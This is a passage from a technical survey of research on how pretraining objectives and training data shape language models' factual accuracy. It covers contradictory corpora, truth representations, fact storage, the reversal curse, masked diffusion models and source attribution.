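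The extra repetition also has drawbacks besides its effect on calibration. With it, T5-small stopped improving at questions about the biographies, although it kept improving without it. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may also bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong. The model hallucinates less because it makes a narrower set of statements, without having learned any more facts.

### Correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem

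In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) examined what happens when the training text contradicts itself. The main corpus contained 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, and nothing in the problem indicated which would follow. In one version the errors were random slips, such as 6*x* + 15 − 4*x* = 2*x* + 11. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem contained the same mistake, such as *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*.

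Earlier studies of contradictory text usually compared the correct answer with a single wrong one, and Krestnikov shows that this comparison is biased. Suppose a model gives 50% of its probability to the correct answer and divides the other 50% equally among 12 possible errors. Each error gets about 4%, so the correct answer wins every comparison, although the model gives truth and falsehood equal weight overall. Krestnikov therefore counts every wrong answer that the error generator could have produced. If *c* is the probability of the correct answer and *e*<sub>1</sub> to *e*<sub>*n*</sub> are the probabilities of the wrong ones, the correct answer's share is

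$$\frac{c}{c+e_1+e_2+\dots+e_n}.$$

A model that reproduces the corpus frequencies scores exactly 50%, however many forms the errors can take. A higher score means the model favours the correct answer more than its frequency in the corpus would predict.

| Parameters | Correct answer's share against all random errors | Pairs in which the correct answer beats one random error | Correct answer's share against a consistent false rule |
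|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

An 86-million-parameter model assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct answer when the alternative was a random error. With a second corpus, built differently, the figure was 59.4%. A model that fully minimised the loss would score 50%, so the preference must come from what a network learns most easily rather than from the loss. A rule of algebra is probably easier to learn than thousands of unrelated errors.

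Small networks also spread probability over answers that never occurred in their training text, so the smaller models' scores below 50% do not mean that they preferred errors. In a related test, Krestnikov trained models on correct solutions only, so the share should have been 100%. It was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but 64.1% at 3.5 million.

The correct answer had no advantage over a consistent false rule at any size. The shares of 43.5% to 48.8% are slightly below half because the wrong solutions were a little shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among problems whose two solutions had the same length, the shares were 46.7% to 49.3%. The result also held for ordinary prose. When Krestnikov made the same substitutions throughout half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan", models preferred the true version in 46% to 49%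 of pairs.

A model's preference for a false answer therefore depends heavily on how many sources share the error. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs, and at 80% this rose to 90%. Scattered errors did less harm. With four different random errors for every correct solution, an 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct answer 36% of the probability, against a baseline of 20%. Scattered errors also split the probability among different wrong answers, which makes it easier for the correct answer to rank first under greedy decoding. The 86-million-parameter models solved 53% of test problems after training with random errors and 36% after training with consistent ones. In the earlier example of Australia's capital, "Sydney" is a consistent error, so more text of the same kind would not remove it.

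### Why Krestnikov withdrew a stronger claim

The first version of the paper argued that training favours truth because truth is easier to compress. Correct mathematics follows a few rules, whereas a set of errors may take a long description. On this view, a model's preference for correct answers should grow as the false system becomes more complex.

The main evidence came from models trained on several false rules at once, where each wrong solution followed one of the rules at random. The correct answer was more probable than the wrong one in 47% of pairs with one false rule and 79% with two. But its share of the probability hardly changed, at 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two. The second rule only split the false half of the probability between two answers, so the correct answer could be more probable than either of them.

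A second experiment used a single false rule that added a number from a table to a product, with longer tables making the rule more complex. In models with 86 million parameters, as the table grew from one entry to 64, the correct answer's share against the one error in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8%. Its share against every error the table could have produced fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. The models had not fully learned which entry applied to which problem and had spread their probability over several.

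Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claims that the preference grows with complexity, that it appears at every model size, and that consistent errors do worse than chance. The result for the table with a single entry remains unexplained. That table is itself a consistent false rule, yet the correct answer's share against it was above 50% at every size. An error's consistency alone may therefore not determine whether a model favors the correct answer.

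Later runs used larger networks based on Alibaba's Qwen3 design and tested them on problems absent from the training text. The figures below show the correct answer's share against all possible errors, for solutions of equal length.

| Wrong answers in the training text | 418 million | 474 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
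| One consistent false rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Error chosen by one digit of the problem | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |
| None | 97.9% | 97.2% | 98.1% | 96.4% | 99.0% |

In the third row, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which error the training text contained. The models could learn this pattern, and the correct answer's share fell below 50%. When the choice of error depended on a calculation that the models failed to learn, the share stayed between 53% and 56%, much as with random errors. The correct answer's advantage thus seems to depend on how unpredictable the errors are to the models.

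The scores below 50% may reflect less certainty about the right answer rather than a preference for the wrong one. Against the specific error that the digit selected, the correct answer still scored 65% at 474 million parameters. Caution is also warranted because the three largest models had at most two runs per condition, and a GPT-2-style network of 413 million parameters showed almost no preference for correct answers over random errors, at 51.2%. The advantage did not grow between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, so these runs give no reason to expect size alone to strengthen it.

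### Inferring whether a text is truthful

In Krestnikov's corpus, the context does not indicate whether a correct or a wrong solution will follow. Real text often contains such clues. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can better predict the second.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, turned this idea into a small mathematical model. Each training text consists of two statements, such as a country with its capital and a politician with a nationality. With probability *ρ* both statements are true, and otherwise both contain attributes picked at random. Suppose that a model has memorised the true attributes. If it also recognises whether the first statement is true, it knows whether to trust its memory for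 the second. If it doesn't, it must hedge, which costs −ln *ρ* on true texts and an extra −ln(1 − *ρ*) on false ones. With many possible attributes, recognising truth therefore lowers the average loss on the second attribute by

$$H(\rho)=-\rho\ln\rho-(1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho).$$

The reduction in loss is largest, at 0.69 nats, when half of the texts are true. At 99% true texts it is only 0.06 nats, but even this was enough in the experiments for a network to learn to represent truth. A single-layer network memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches. After about 7,500 batches, it also began to represent whether the first statement was true, and a weighted sum of its internal values could recover this. At about the same time, it learned to give less probability to the second subject's memorised attribute when the first statement was false.

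The network does this by comparing the first attribute in the text with the one it has memorised. When they match, parts of the internal signal cancel, leaving a shorter vector than when they don't. A standard step called normalisation then rescales all vectors to the same length, which strengthens the prediction for the second attribute after a true statement and weakens it after a false one. Small transformers trained on simple English sentences went through the same two stages, first memorising facts and then separating true texts from false ones.

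"Truth" here means the attribute that appears most often with a subject in the training text. If most texts had given Sydney as Australia's capital, the same mechanism would have classified Canberra as false. The experiments also assume that the two statements in a text are always true or false together.

There is little evidence that errors cluster in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues used a collection of 2,913 news articles in which events are labelled by whether the article presents them as having happened. They found that two events from the same article were both labelled "false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But an accurate report that a strike did not take place would be labelled "false", so the result is weak evidence about whether errors cluster.

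A test of Llama-3-8B, an open Meta model trained on ordinary text, is more persuasive. The probability it assigned to the right answer about a person's language was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after true ones. The theory predicts this, but a model that simply imitates the pattern of its context might do the same. Other researchers had already found internal representations of truth in large models, and the toy model illustrates one way prediction alone could produce them.

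### Truthful and untruthful personas

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed a related explanation, that models group the sources of their training text into "personas", clusters of writers with similar beliefs and styles. Encyclopedias and public health agencies might belong to a truthful persona and conspiracy websites to an untruthful one. A model could then recognise the persona from the context and imitate it, even on a topic that the source had never discussed. The hypothesis covers only falsehoods that appear in the training text, not those that a model makes up.

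To test whether such groups are necessary, Joshi and colleagues trained small networks on equations from artificial sources. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction, and every equation began with a label for its source. In one corpus, some sources were reliable on all operators and others on none. In the other, different sources were reliable on different operators, so there was no truthful group. The researchers then tested which meaning the network gave an operator when the equation came from a source it had never seen use that operator.

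Networks trained on a corpus with a truthful group predicted that reliable sources would remain reliable and unreliable ones would remain unreliable. Without such a group, they often predicted false results even for the most reliable source, because the source most similar to it had been wrong about that operator. Whether truthfulness carried over to new cases therefore depended on the structure of the corpus. But real text rarely labels its source so clearly, and the experiment also rested on the assumption that reliable sources agree on most matters.

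Joshi and colleagues also fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-trained model, on true answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Its share of truthful answers to unrelated questions in the test rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia questions did not help, so practice at answering questions cannot explain the gain.

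However, the gain may not mean that the model became more truthful in general. Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and "no" is often the right reply, so a model could improve by learning to disagree. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, while fine-tuning on false answers clearly lowered the score, to 31%.

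In the persona theory, the clues to whether text is true can include style, such as a formal tone, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues' networks had no stylistic clues and could only compare a statement with what they had memorised. Under either theory, pretraining rewards a model for detecting false text and continuing it with more false text. A model may therefore represent the truth internally and still give a false answer when the context resembles untruthful text.

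### When a model can retrieve a stored fact

A model may also answer wrongly because it cannot retrieve a stored fact. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) created biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They pretrained networks on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. Answering the test questions required retrieving facts that had appeared only in the biographies.

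| Biographies per person | Wording | Order of sentences | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Single version | Fixed | 9.7% |
| One | Single version | Shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five | Same each time | Shuffled | 70% |
| Five | Varied | Fixed | 41% |
| Five | Varied | Shuffled | 96.6% |

When trained on one biography per person, the networks could reproduce the text almost perfectly but could hardly answer questions about it. A larger network trained on each biography 1,350 times also failed. The network could name a person's employer when given the biography up to that point, but not when given only the person's name. This was because it had in effect learned that someone with a certain birth date and university works at a certain company. Varying the wording and order within the biographies made such shortcuts unreliable and pushed the network to link each fact to the name.

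This complicates counting how often a fact appears, because a fact repeated a thousand times in the same words is no longer a singleton, yet a model may still be unable to use it in an answer. The finding also makes it more plausible that invented references come from poor storage, as Kalai and colleagues suspect, though Allen-Zhu and Li did not test references.

Text about well-known people can help a model learn facts about obscure ones. When Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, accuracy on people with a single biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect, so the extra biographies seem to have taught the network how to store facts of this kind. Including questions and answers in pretraining also raised accuracy, to 86.6% for people who had one biography and no questions of their own.

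Masked training did not solve the problem. A BERT-style network learned to answer questions about people's birth dates and most fields of study, but did poorly on places, universities and employers. When only one word of "Bellevue, WA" is hidden, the other word is the best clue, so training does little to make the network link the city to the person.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effective LLM Knowledge Learning via Model Generalization*, found the same benefit of varied wording in a model that had already learned from ordinary text, not just from templates. They continued pretraining Qwen 2, a 1.5-billion-parameter Alibaba model, on biographies of 1,000 invented people. It answered questions much better after reading three versions of each biography than after reading one.

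### When confident false answers begin

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked a 44-million-parameter network as it learned similar biographies. The network first learned how common each birthplace or employer was overall. Its performance then plateaued while it developed the internal connections needed to look up facts by name, and it learned facts about individuals only after this plateau. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. It was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, which may partly explain the benefit of including celebrities.

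The researchers tested the network on 16,000 people who were absent from its training text. Early in training, it predicted their attributes according to overall frequencies, which is the best a model can do without information about them. At almost the same time as it learned facts about the people in its training text, it began to confidently favour particular wrong answers for the absent ones.

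Suppose there are 100 equally common subjects of study. For an unknown person, a model that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of 4.61 nats, while one that puts 90% on a single subject has an average loss of 6.83 nats. An answer drawn at random from either distribution is wrong 99% of the time, so the overconfident model makes no more errors, but its probabilities no longer show that it is guessing. Training doesn't correct this, because the loss covers only people who appear in the text, and the biographies never contain "I don't know".

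The network was still less confident about unknown people than about known ones. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that such hallucinations are detectable to some extent, at least across many cases. They suspect that the confidence gap would narrow if a network of the same size had to store information about more people, because the names would become harder to tell apart. They did not test this.

Fine-tuning the network on new people made it lose much of its knowledge of the original people within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new text only partly prevented the loss. Fine-tuning on people who had appeared rarely in pretraining worked better, raising accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70% without the same loss.

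## Experiments that change the prediction task

The experiments with true and false text mostly kept next-token prediction and changed the training text. To learn how next-token and masked training differ in their effects, researchers have to apply both tasks to the same text and compare the results. Most of these comparisons concern one failure, the reversal curse, in which a model that learned "A is B" cannot answer a question that gives B and asks for A.

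### Learning a fact in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI next-token model, on facts about invented people, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". In one set of 30 facts, the name always came before the description, and in another set of 30 it always came after. A third set gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings per order, and the test questions used new wordings.

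| Order in training | Correct when the question keeps that order | Correct when the question reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the reversed questions gave the model a description, it assigned the right name no more probability than the name of another invented person. The result was the same for four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. These were fine-tuning experiments, but Berglund and colleagues note that Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure in networks trained from scratch.

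A test using facts about real people was less direct, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 learned from. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When Berglund and colleagues gave it the parents it had named and asked for the child, it named the child correctly 33% of the time.

The same models can easily reverse the statement "A is B" when it is in the prompt. They can therefore apply the rule, but training on the statement does not store the fact in a form they can retrieve when asked the reverse question. The problem is hard to see with famous facts because they tend to appear in both orders in large corpora, while a fact that appears only once is usually stated in just one order.

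### Why the loss permits this

Take a text of two tokens, a name *x*<sub>1</sub> followed by a description *x*<sub>2</sub>. The next-token loss is

$$L=-\ln P(x_1)-\ln P(x_2\mid x_1).$$

Suppose the corpus pairs 1,000 equally common composers with one work each. The best model gives each name a probability of 0.1% and, after a name, gives the right work 100%. Its loss is 6.91 nats for the name and zero for the work. By Bayes' rule, these probabilities also settle the reverse question:

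$$P(x_1\mid x_2)=\frac{P(x_2\mid x_1)\,P(x_1)}{P(x_2)}=\frac{1\times 0.001}{0.001}=1.$$

But when given the work first, a network computes a new prediction from an input that never occurred in training, rather than applying Bayes' rule to its own outputs. The training loss does not include that prediction, so the network can minimize the loss no matter what it would answer.

A training step on "A is B" raises the score of B in a context that contains A, and it may change the network's internal representation of A so that it carries information about B. The update depends only on how well the network predicted B from A, even though it would be sensible to change the representation of B as well. Berglund and colleagues therefore call the update "myopic".

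*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) analyses the reversal curse in a simplified one-layer network. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) summarises the proof as showing that training strengthens the weight from A to B but not the weight from B to A. The probability of the forward answer approaches 100%, while the reverse answer's never rises above chance.

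Left-to-right training can still sometimes teach reversal if the corpus gives many facts in both orders. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) shows this with ordinary next-token transformers trained on facts that used a single symbol for each entity and each relation. The networks saw both directions for one group of entities and only one direction for another. On the missing directions they reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.81 to 0.98, where 1 means that the right answer always ranked first and 0.5 could mean that it always ranked second.

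Wang and Sun therefore blame how networks handle names. A name consists of several tokens, and the network represents a person differently when reading the name than when about to produce it. Similar names also interfere with each other during training. On this account, the prediction task is only one cause of the curse.

### Predicting in every order

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, treat reversal as one case of a wider problem. The chain rule holds for any order of the tokens, so a text of *D* tokens has *D*! equally valid factorisations. Next-token training fits only one of them, and the model may do badly on the rest. Their example is a database of football players in which the name always precedes the statistics. A model could memorise it perfectly and still invent names when asked for players of a certain nationality and position.

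Masked training predicts words from context on both sides, but BERT's version mostly fails to solve the problem because it hides a fixed 15% of tokens. The chance that it hides all four tokens of a four-token name is 0.15<sup>4</sup>, or about one in 2,000. Otherwise, part of the name stays visible and makes the rest easy to guess, as with "Bellevue, WA" in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. If the masking rate is instead chosen uniformly between 0% and 100% for each text, the chance rises to one in five.

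Kitouni and colleagues compared the three tasks on artificial key-value pairs and on questions about Wikipedia passages. For the Wikipedia test, they trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch.

| Test and direction | Next-token | Masked, fixed rate | Masked, varying rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial pairs, forward | 100% | 21% | 100% |
| Artificial pairs, backward | 0% | 22% | 100% |
| Wikipedia, forward | 14% | 3.4% | 11% |
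| Wikipedia, backward | 4.3% | 2.7% | 7.9% |

On real text, the varying rate nearly doubled accuracy on backward questions but lowered it on forward ones. Next-token and varying-rate training both averaged about 9% across the two directions. The varying-rate task is also harder to learn. On invented biographies, backward accuracy kept improving long after forward accuracy reached 100%, and ended at 68%.

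Developers can also keep next-token prediction and change the text. Reversing every token does not help, because the model then learns to produce names backwards. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues reversed the text but kept names and other chosen phrases intact, which greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. Training on reversed text can also lead to false inferences, since "Alice likes Bob" does not imply that Bob likes Alice. When Kitouni and colleagues tested such one-way relations, a model trained on reversed text drew the wrong inference 44% of the time. Marking the reversed passages with special symbols removed the error.

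### What masked training stores

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines what changes inside a model when masking overcomes the reversal curse. The experiments used four collections of facts: artificial three-token facts, comparisons between nonsense words, the invented celebrities of Berglund and colleagues, and a hierarchy of made-up categories. In most of the tests, the training data included many facts in both directions to establish that the relation was reversible. The test facts appeared only as "A > B", and the model was given B and had to supply A, which the paper calls the source.

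The experiments compared next-token training, ordinary masked training and a hybrid for next-token models, in which the model reads a copy of the sentence with blanks in it and then predicts the complete sentence from left to right. The table gives accuracy on reversed questions for the three collections that were also used in a decisive control.

| Facts | Masked training | Hybrid | Either one, if A is never a target |
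|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Ordinary next-token training scored close to zero throughout. The gap between the masked and hybrid columns is harder to interpret, because every test except the artificial facts compares BERT-Large (340 million parameters) with Google's Gemma-3 (4 billion). The last column is more informative, because the only change within each method is that training never hid A. The network then could not produce A, even though A appeared beside B in every example.

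In the forward direction, too, a masked network that was never trained to predict B could not complete "A >" with B, although it had used B as a clue throughout training. Seeing a word in context therefore did not teach the network to produce it. Coda-Forno and colleagues point out that post-training often computes the loss only on the answer, so models may not learn to produce information that appears only in the question.

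One test of whether a successful model holds one fact or two compared its internal states for "A > B" and for the reversed statement. The two states were far apart, and a linear classifier found no distinctive change in state between a fact and its reverse. With the hybrid, the change looked like one between unrelated facts, and with masked training it resembled a change to another fact about the same entity. The models thus seem to store each direction separately, though a nonlinear link between the two remains possible.

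The results on artificial facts also raise a problem for Wang and Sun's account. Coda-Forno and colleagues made each entity a single token, as Wang and Sun did, yet next-token training failed. The two experiments differ in several ways, such as the random tokens that Coda-Forno and colleagues placed around each fact, and it is unclear which difference matters.

### Masked diffusion models

Varying the masking rate also turns masked training into a way of generating text. A masked diffusion model learns to restore texts in which each token has been hidden with probability *t*, where *t* varies evenly between 0 and 1. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained one called LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, on 2.3 trillion tokens. Its loss is

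$$L_{\text{diffusion}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}}\ln P(x_i\mid x_t)\right],$$

where *x<sub>t</sub>* is the damaged text and 𝔼 denotes the average over texts, masking rates and random choices of what to hide. The factor 1/*t* compensates for the small number of hidden tokens at low rates.

A diffusion language model writes an answer by starting with a row of blanks and predicting all of them at once. It keeps the predictions it is most confident about, blanks out the rest and predicts again until the text is complete. Its training loss, unlike BERT's, is an upper bound on the negative log-probability of a whole text. Kalai and colleagues' theorem on false answers therefore applies to diffusion models, provided they are calibrated as the theorem defines it.

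Masked diffusion makes forward and backward recall more even. When Nie and colleagues asked models to supply the next or the previous line of well-known Chinese poems, GPT-4o got 82.7% right forwards and 34.3% backwards. LLaDA, a masked diffusion model, did better backwards, at 42.4%, but much worse forwards, at 48.8%.

Jeon and colleagues regard the usual explanation, that random masking teaches a model to predict A from B, as incomplete. A text that says "A is B" trains the model to fill the blank in "□ is B", whereas the reverse question has the form "B is □". The clue and the answer are the same in both, but their positions differ, and nothing in the loss ensures that training on one form helps with the other.

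Their explanation lies in the architecture. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to decide how much each position draws on every other. In a one-layer network, the score for A at the blank is

$$\text{score}(A)=\sum_k \alpha_k\,Y_{A,x_k}.$$

Here *α<sub>k</sub>* is the attention weight from the blank to position *k*, and *Y<sub>A,B</sub>* measures how strongly the token B counts as evidence for A. In most current designs, position affects *α* but not *Y*. Training on "□ is B" raises *Y<sub>A,B</sub>*, and answering "B is □" uses the same value, as long as the blank's attention weight on B is still large enough. Next-token training on "A is B" instead raises *Y<sub>B,A</sub>*, a different entry that measures how strongly A counts as evidence for B. This fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that the two directions of a fact are stored separately.

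Jeon and colleagues tested the idea on short strings containing one lowercase and one uppercase letter, with the lowercase letter always first in training. Across four string lengths, a one-layer diffusion model recovered the lowercase letter in 34% to 56% of reversed strings, while a next-token model recovered it in none. They then changed only how the diffusion network encodes position. For strings of ten tokens, reverse accuracy was 11.5% with an older method that mixes position into the stored evidence, 43.1% with the common method called RoPE, and 99.8% with one called ALiBi. Because the text and loss were the same, these differences came from the architecture.

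The proofs cover only one-layer networks. Training LLaDA on forward statements did steadily raise the probability of the reverse answer, though it stayed below that of the forward answer. The theory also doesn't explain how a model learns that "parent" is the inverse of "child", or when it should not reverse a statement.

### A partial cure

He, Wei and colleagues (*DiffER*, 2026) measured how much of the reversal curse remains in LLaDA. They continued the model's pretraining on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B" and then trained it to answer one form of question about them. Their remedy, also called DiffER, masks whole names at once and adds some reversed statements and exercises on inverse relations.

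| Question | Answer | LLaDA | LLaDA with DiffER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | B | 92.0% | 97.8% |
| Whose child is A? | B | 24.5% | 28.1% |
| Who is B's child? | A | 46.7% | 49.8% |
| Whose parent is B? | A | 24.9% | 26.3% |

The second question goes from A to B, as in training, yet rewording it lowered accuracy as much as reversing it did. Some apparent reversal failures may therefore be failures to handle new wording. About 27% of the errors were broken names, whose parts the model had filled in separately. The remedy improved results by only one to six percentage points.

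*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) offers a reason for this sensitivity to wording. The researchers hid both the subject and the object of a fact, restored one internal state of LLaDA at a time and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. In the first attention layer, information from the words for the relation moved to the position of whichever entity was visible, which accounted for 84% of that layer's effect. The next eight feed-forward layers used the combined representation to retrieve the fact.

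In a next-token model, a subject's position cannot attend to the relation words to its right, so the model first gathers many attributes of the subject and selects the relevant one later, at the end of the prompt. In a diffusion model, by contrast, the key to a fact already includes the wording and direction of the question, so a differently worded question may not match it.

Guo and colleagues tested this by editing facts in two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. From a single statement, they made many partly masked versions in both directions and adjusted the early layers to fit all of them. Correct answers to reverse questions about the edited facts rose from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream. Published editing methods for next-token models gained less than three points. The new method writes one entry for each direction, so it improves reverse answers but leaves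 the two directions separate.

### Factual accuracy at equal size

There is little evidence on whether either task makes models more truthful in general. In the most direct comparison, *Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) paired two diffusion models with next-token models of similar size, all without post-training. The first two columns of figures come from short questions based on Wikipedia. The last column shows how often a model accepted a question about something that does not exist.

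| Model | Training task | Correct | Wrong, of questions attempted | Accepted a nonexistent thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | Next-token | 10.3% | 85.9% | 73.4% |
| LLaDA-8B | Masked diffusion | 3.9% | 95.1% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Next-token | 9.1% | 89.1% | 94.1% |
| Dream-7B | Masked diffusion | 6.0% | 92.5% | 98.5% |

The diffusion models did worse on all three measures, but the prediction task may not be the reason. LLaMA-3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, over six times as many as LLaDA. Dream is a closer match to Qwen2.5 because it started from Qwen2.5's parameters, but the further training that converted it may have erased some facts, and Guo and Tan acknowledge that it shifts what the model knows. Guo and Tan also had the diffusion models fill in up to 1,024 blanks at once, more than their training had prepared them for.

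Some of the failures were broken text rather than plausible falsehoods. Among the broken outputs that Guo and Tan labelled, 60% of LLaDA's contained unfinished or empty passages, and 58% of Dream's switched to unrelated topics such as programming. These models cannot revise a token after fixing it, so an early mistake distorts the text they write around it. Giving Dream more steps to fill in the blanks improved its long answers, but LLaDA's stayed about the same.

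On MMLU, however, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, LLaDA scored 65.9% and LLaMA-3-8B scored 65.4%, even though LLaMA had trained on far more text. Choosing among given answers may suit a diffusion model better than producing a name without options. Nie and colleagues also trained pairs of diffusion and next-token models. The one-billion-parameter pair used the same data and architecture, and the larger pairs differed slightly in size. The two types performed similarly overall on six tasks. The diffusion models did worse on PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects, but the gap narrowed with more training.

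Other well-controlled comparisons address different questions. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) matched data, training steps and network dimensions, and examined fluency and variety. In samples of 1,000 texts per model, 93.4% of the diffusion model's texts had a unique opening, compared with 3.3% of the next-token model's. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) also held the architecture and data fixed, but examined how well models trained on each task learn from a small corpus.

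The order in which a model generates words can also affect its accuracy, even when its training stays the same. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which a diffusion model called Dimple described photographs. When Dimple generated words in its usual flexible order, 19.6% of the objects it mentioned were not in the picture, compared with 16.2% when it wrote from left to right. The parameters were identical in both cases, so training cannot explain the difference, though image captions are a narrow test.

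*Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) reports on networks trained on both next-token and masked prediction. On a scale where guessing scores 0% and perfection 100%, one of them scored 35.1% on CommonsenseQA when it read the question from left to right, and 40.0% when it could read the question in both directions. Reading in both directions made almost no difference on MMLU. In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) scaled diffusion models to 100 billion parameters, but we can learn little about the effect of the prediction task from a larger model without comparing it to a next-token model of the same size trained on the same text.

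### Lowering the probability of frequent falsehoods

Liu and colleagues' PretrainRL keeps next-token prediction but adds a second term to the loss. It targets cases where a frequent fact crowds out a rare one, as in their example of the red and blue shoes. When a model was asked what Yungay is the capital of, the right answer, Yungay Province, ranked only 29th among its candidates.

The method first asks a base model many questions of the same kind and collects the 20 answers it produces most often. For each training question it pairs the true answer, *o*<sub>w</sub>, with five false ones, *o*<sub>l</sub>, from this list. It then applies direct preference optimisation, a technique from post-training that Liu and colleagues count as reinforcement learning:

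$$L=-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{P(o_w)}{P_0(o_w)}-\beta\ln\frac{P(o_l)}{P_0(o_l)}\right)+\lambda L_{\text{next-token}}.$$

*P*<sub>0</sub> is the probability before this training, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β and λ are adjustable weights. The first term depends only on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so halving the probability of the falsehood lowers the term as much as doubling that of the truth. A model could therefore make this term small while the true answer stayed improbable. The ordinary next-token term pushes the true answer's probability up.

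| Accuracy on PopQA | Before | Further next-token training | PretrainRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.1% | 30.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3% | 38.5% | 48.6% |
| Llama3-8B | 23.7% | 13.4% | 50.2% |

Both terms were necessary. With the preference term alone, accuracy fell to 9.7% for Qwen3-4B and 13.1% for Qwen3-8B. The full method raised the accuracy of Qwen3-14B, the largest model tested, from 19.4% to 63.4%. It also lowered Qwen3-4B's score on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, from 71.8% to 66.1%, though the model's score on one mathematics test improved.

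These gains mainly show how well the method stores facts that its developers supply, because the training questions came from the same datasets as the test, and the models saw the PopQA questions three times. The method also starts from models that have already had ordinary pretraining, so the results don't show what would happen if the preference term were present from the beginning. It also needs a list of true answers, which plain text doesn't provide.

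Liu and colleagues chose this approach partly because they think that teaching a model to say "I don't know" hides its errors without fixing them. But after PretrainRL, Qwen3-8B still answered about half of the PopQA questions incorrectly, and neither term of the loss rewards it for abstaining instead.

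## Studies of where a model's claims come from

Changing the prediction task can help a model retrieve a fact, but the model's answer still comes without a source. Every batch of training text adjusts the same parameters, so each parameter is the sum of a huge number of small changes, with no record of which document caused which. The survey *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) concludes that linking an output to all its possible sources would require a thorough tracing mechanism or a map from each group of parameters to its training samples.

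Such a map would be far larger than the model. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) calculated how each of 365 million training passages would change an 8-billion-parameter model, and stored a compressed summary of each result. The summaries filled 87 terabytes, while the model takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

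The people who collect web text usually know each page's address, but developers commonly pretrain without it, as Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) point out in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*. Some addresses appear within a text, for example in a list of references, but learning to predict an address there does little to teach a model to produce it after a paraphrase of the page it links to.

### Two meanings of "source"

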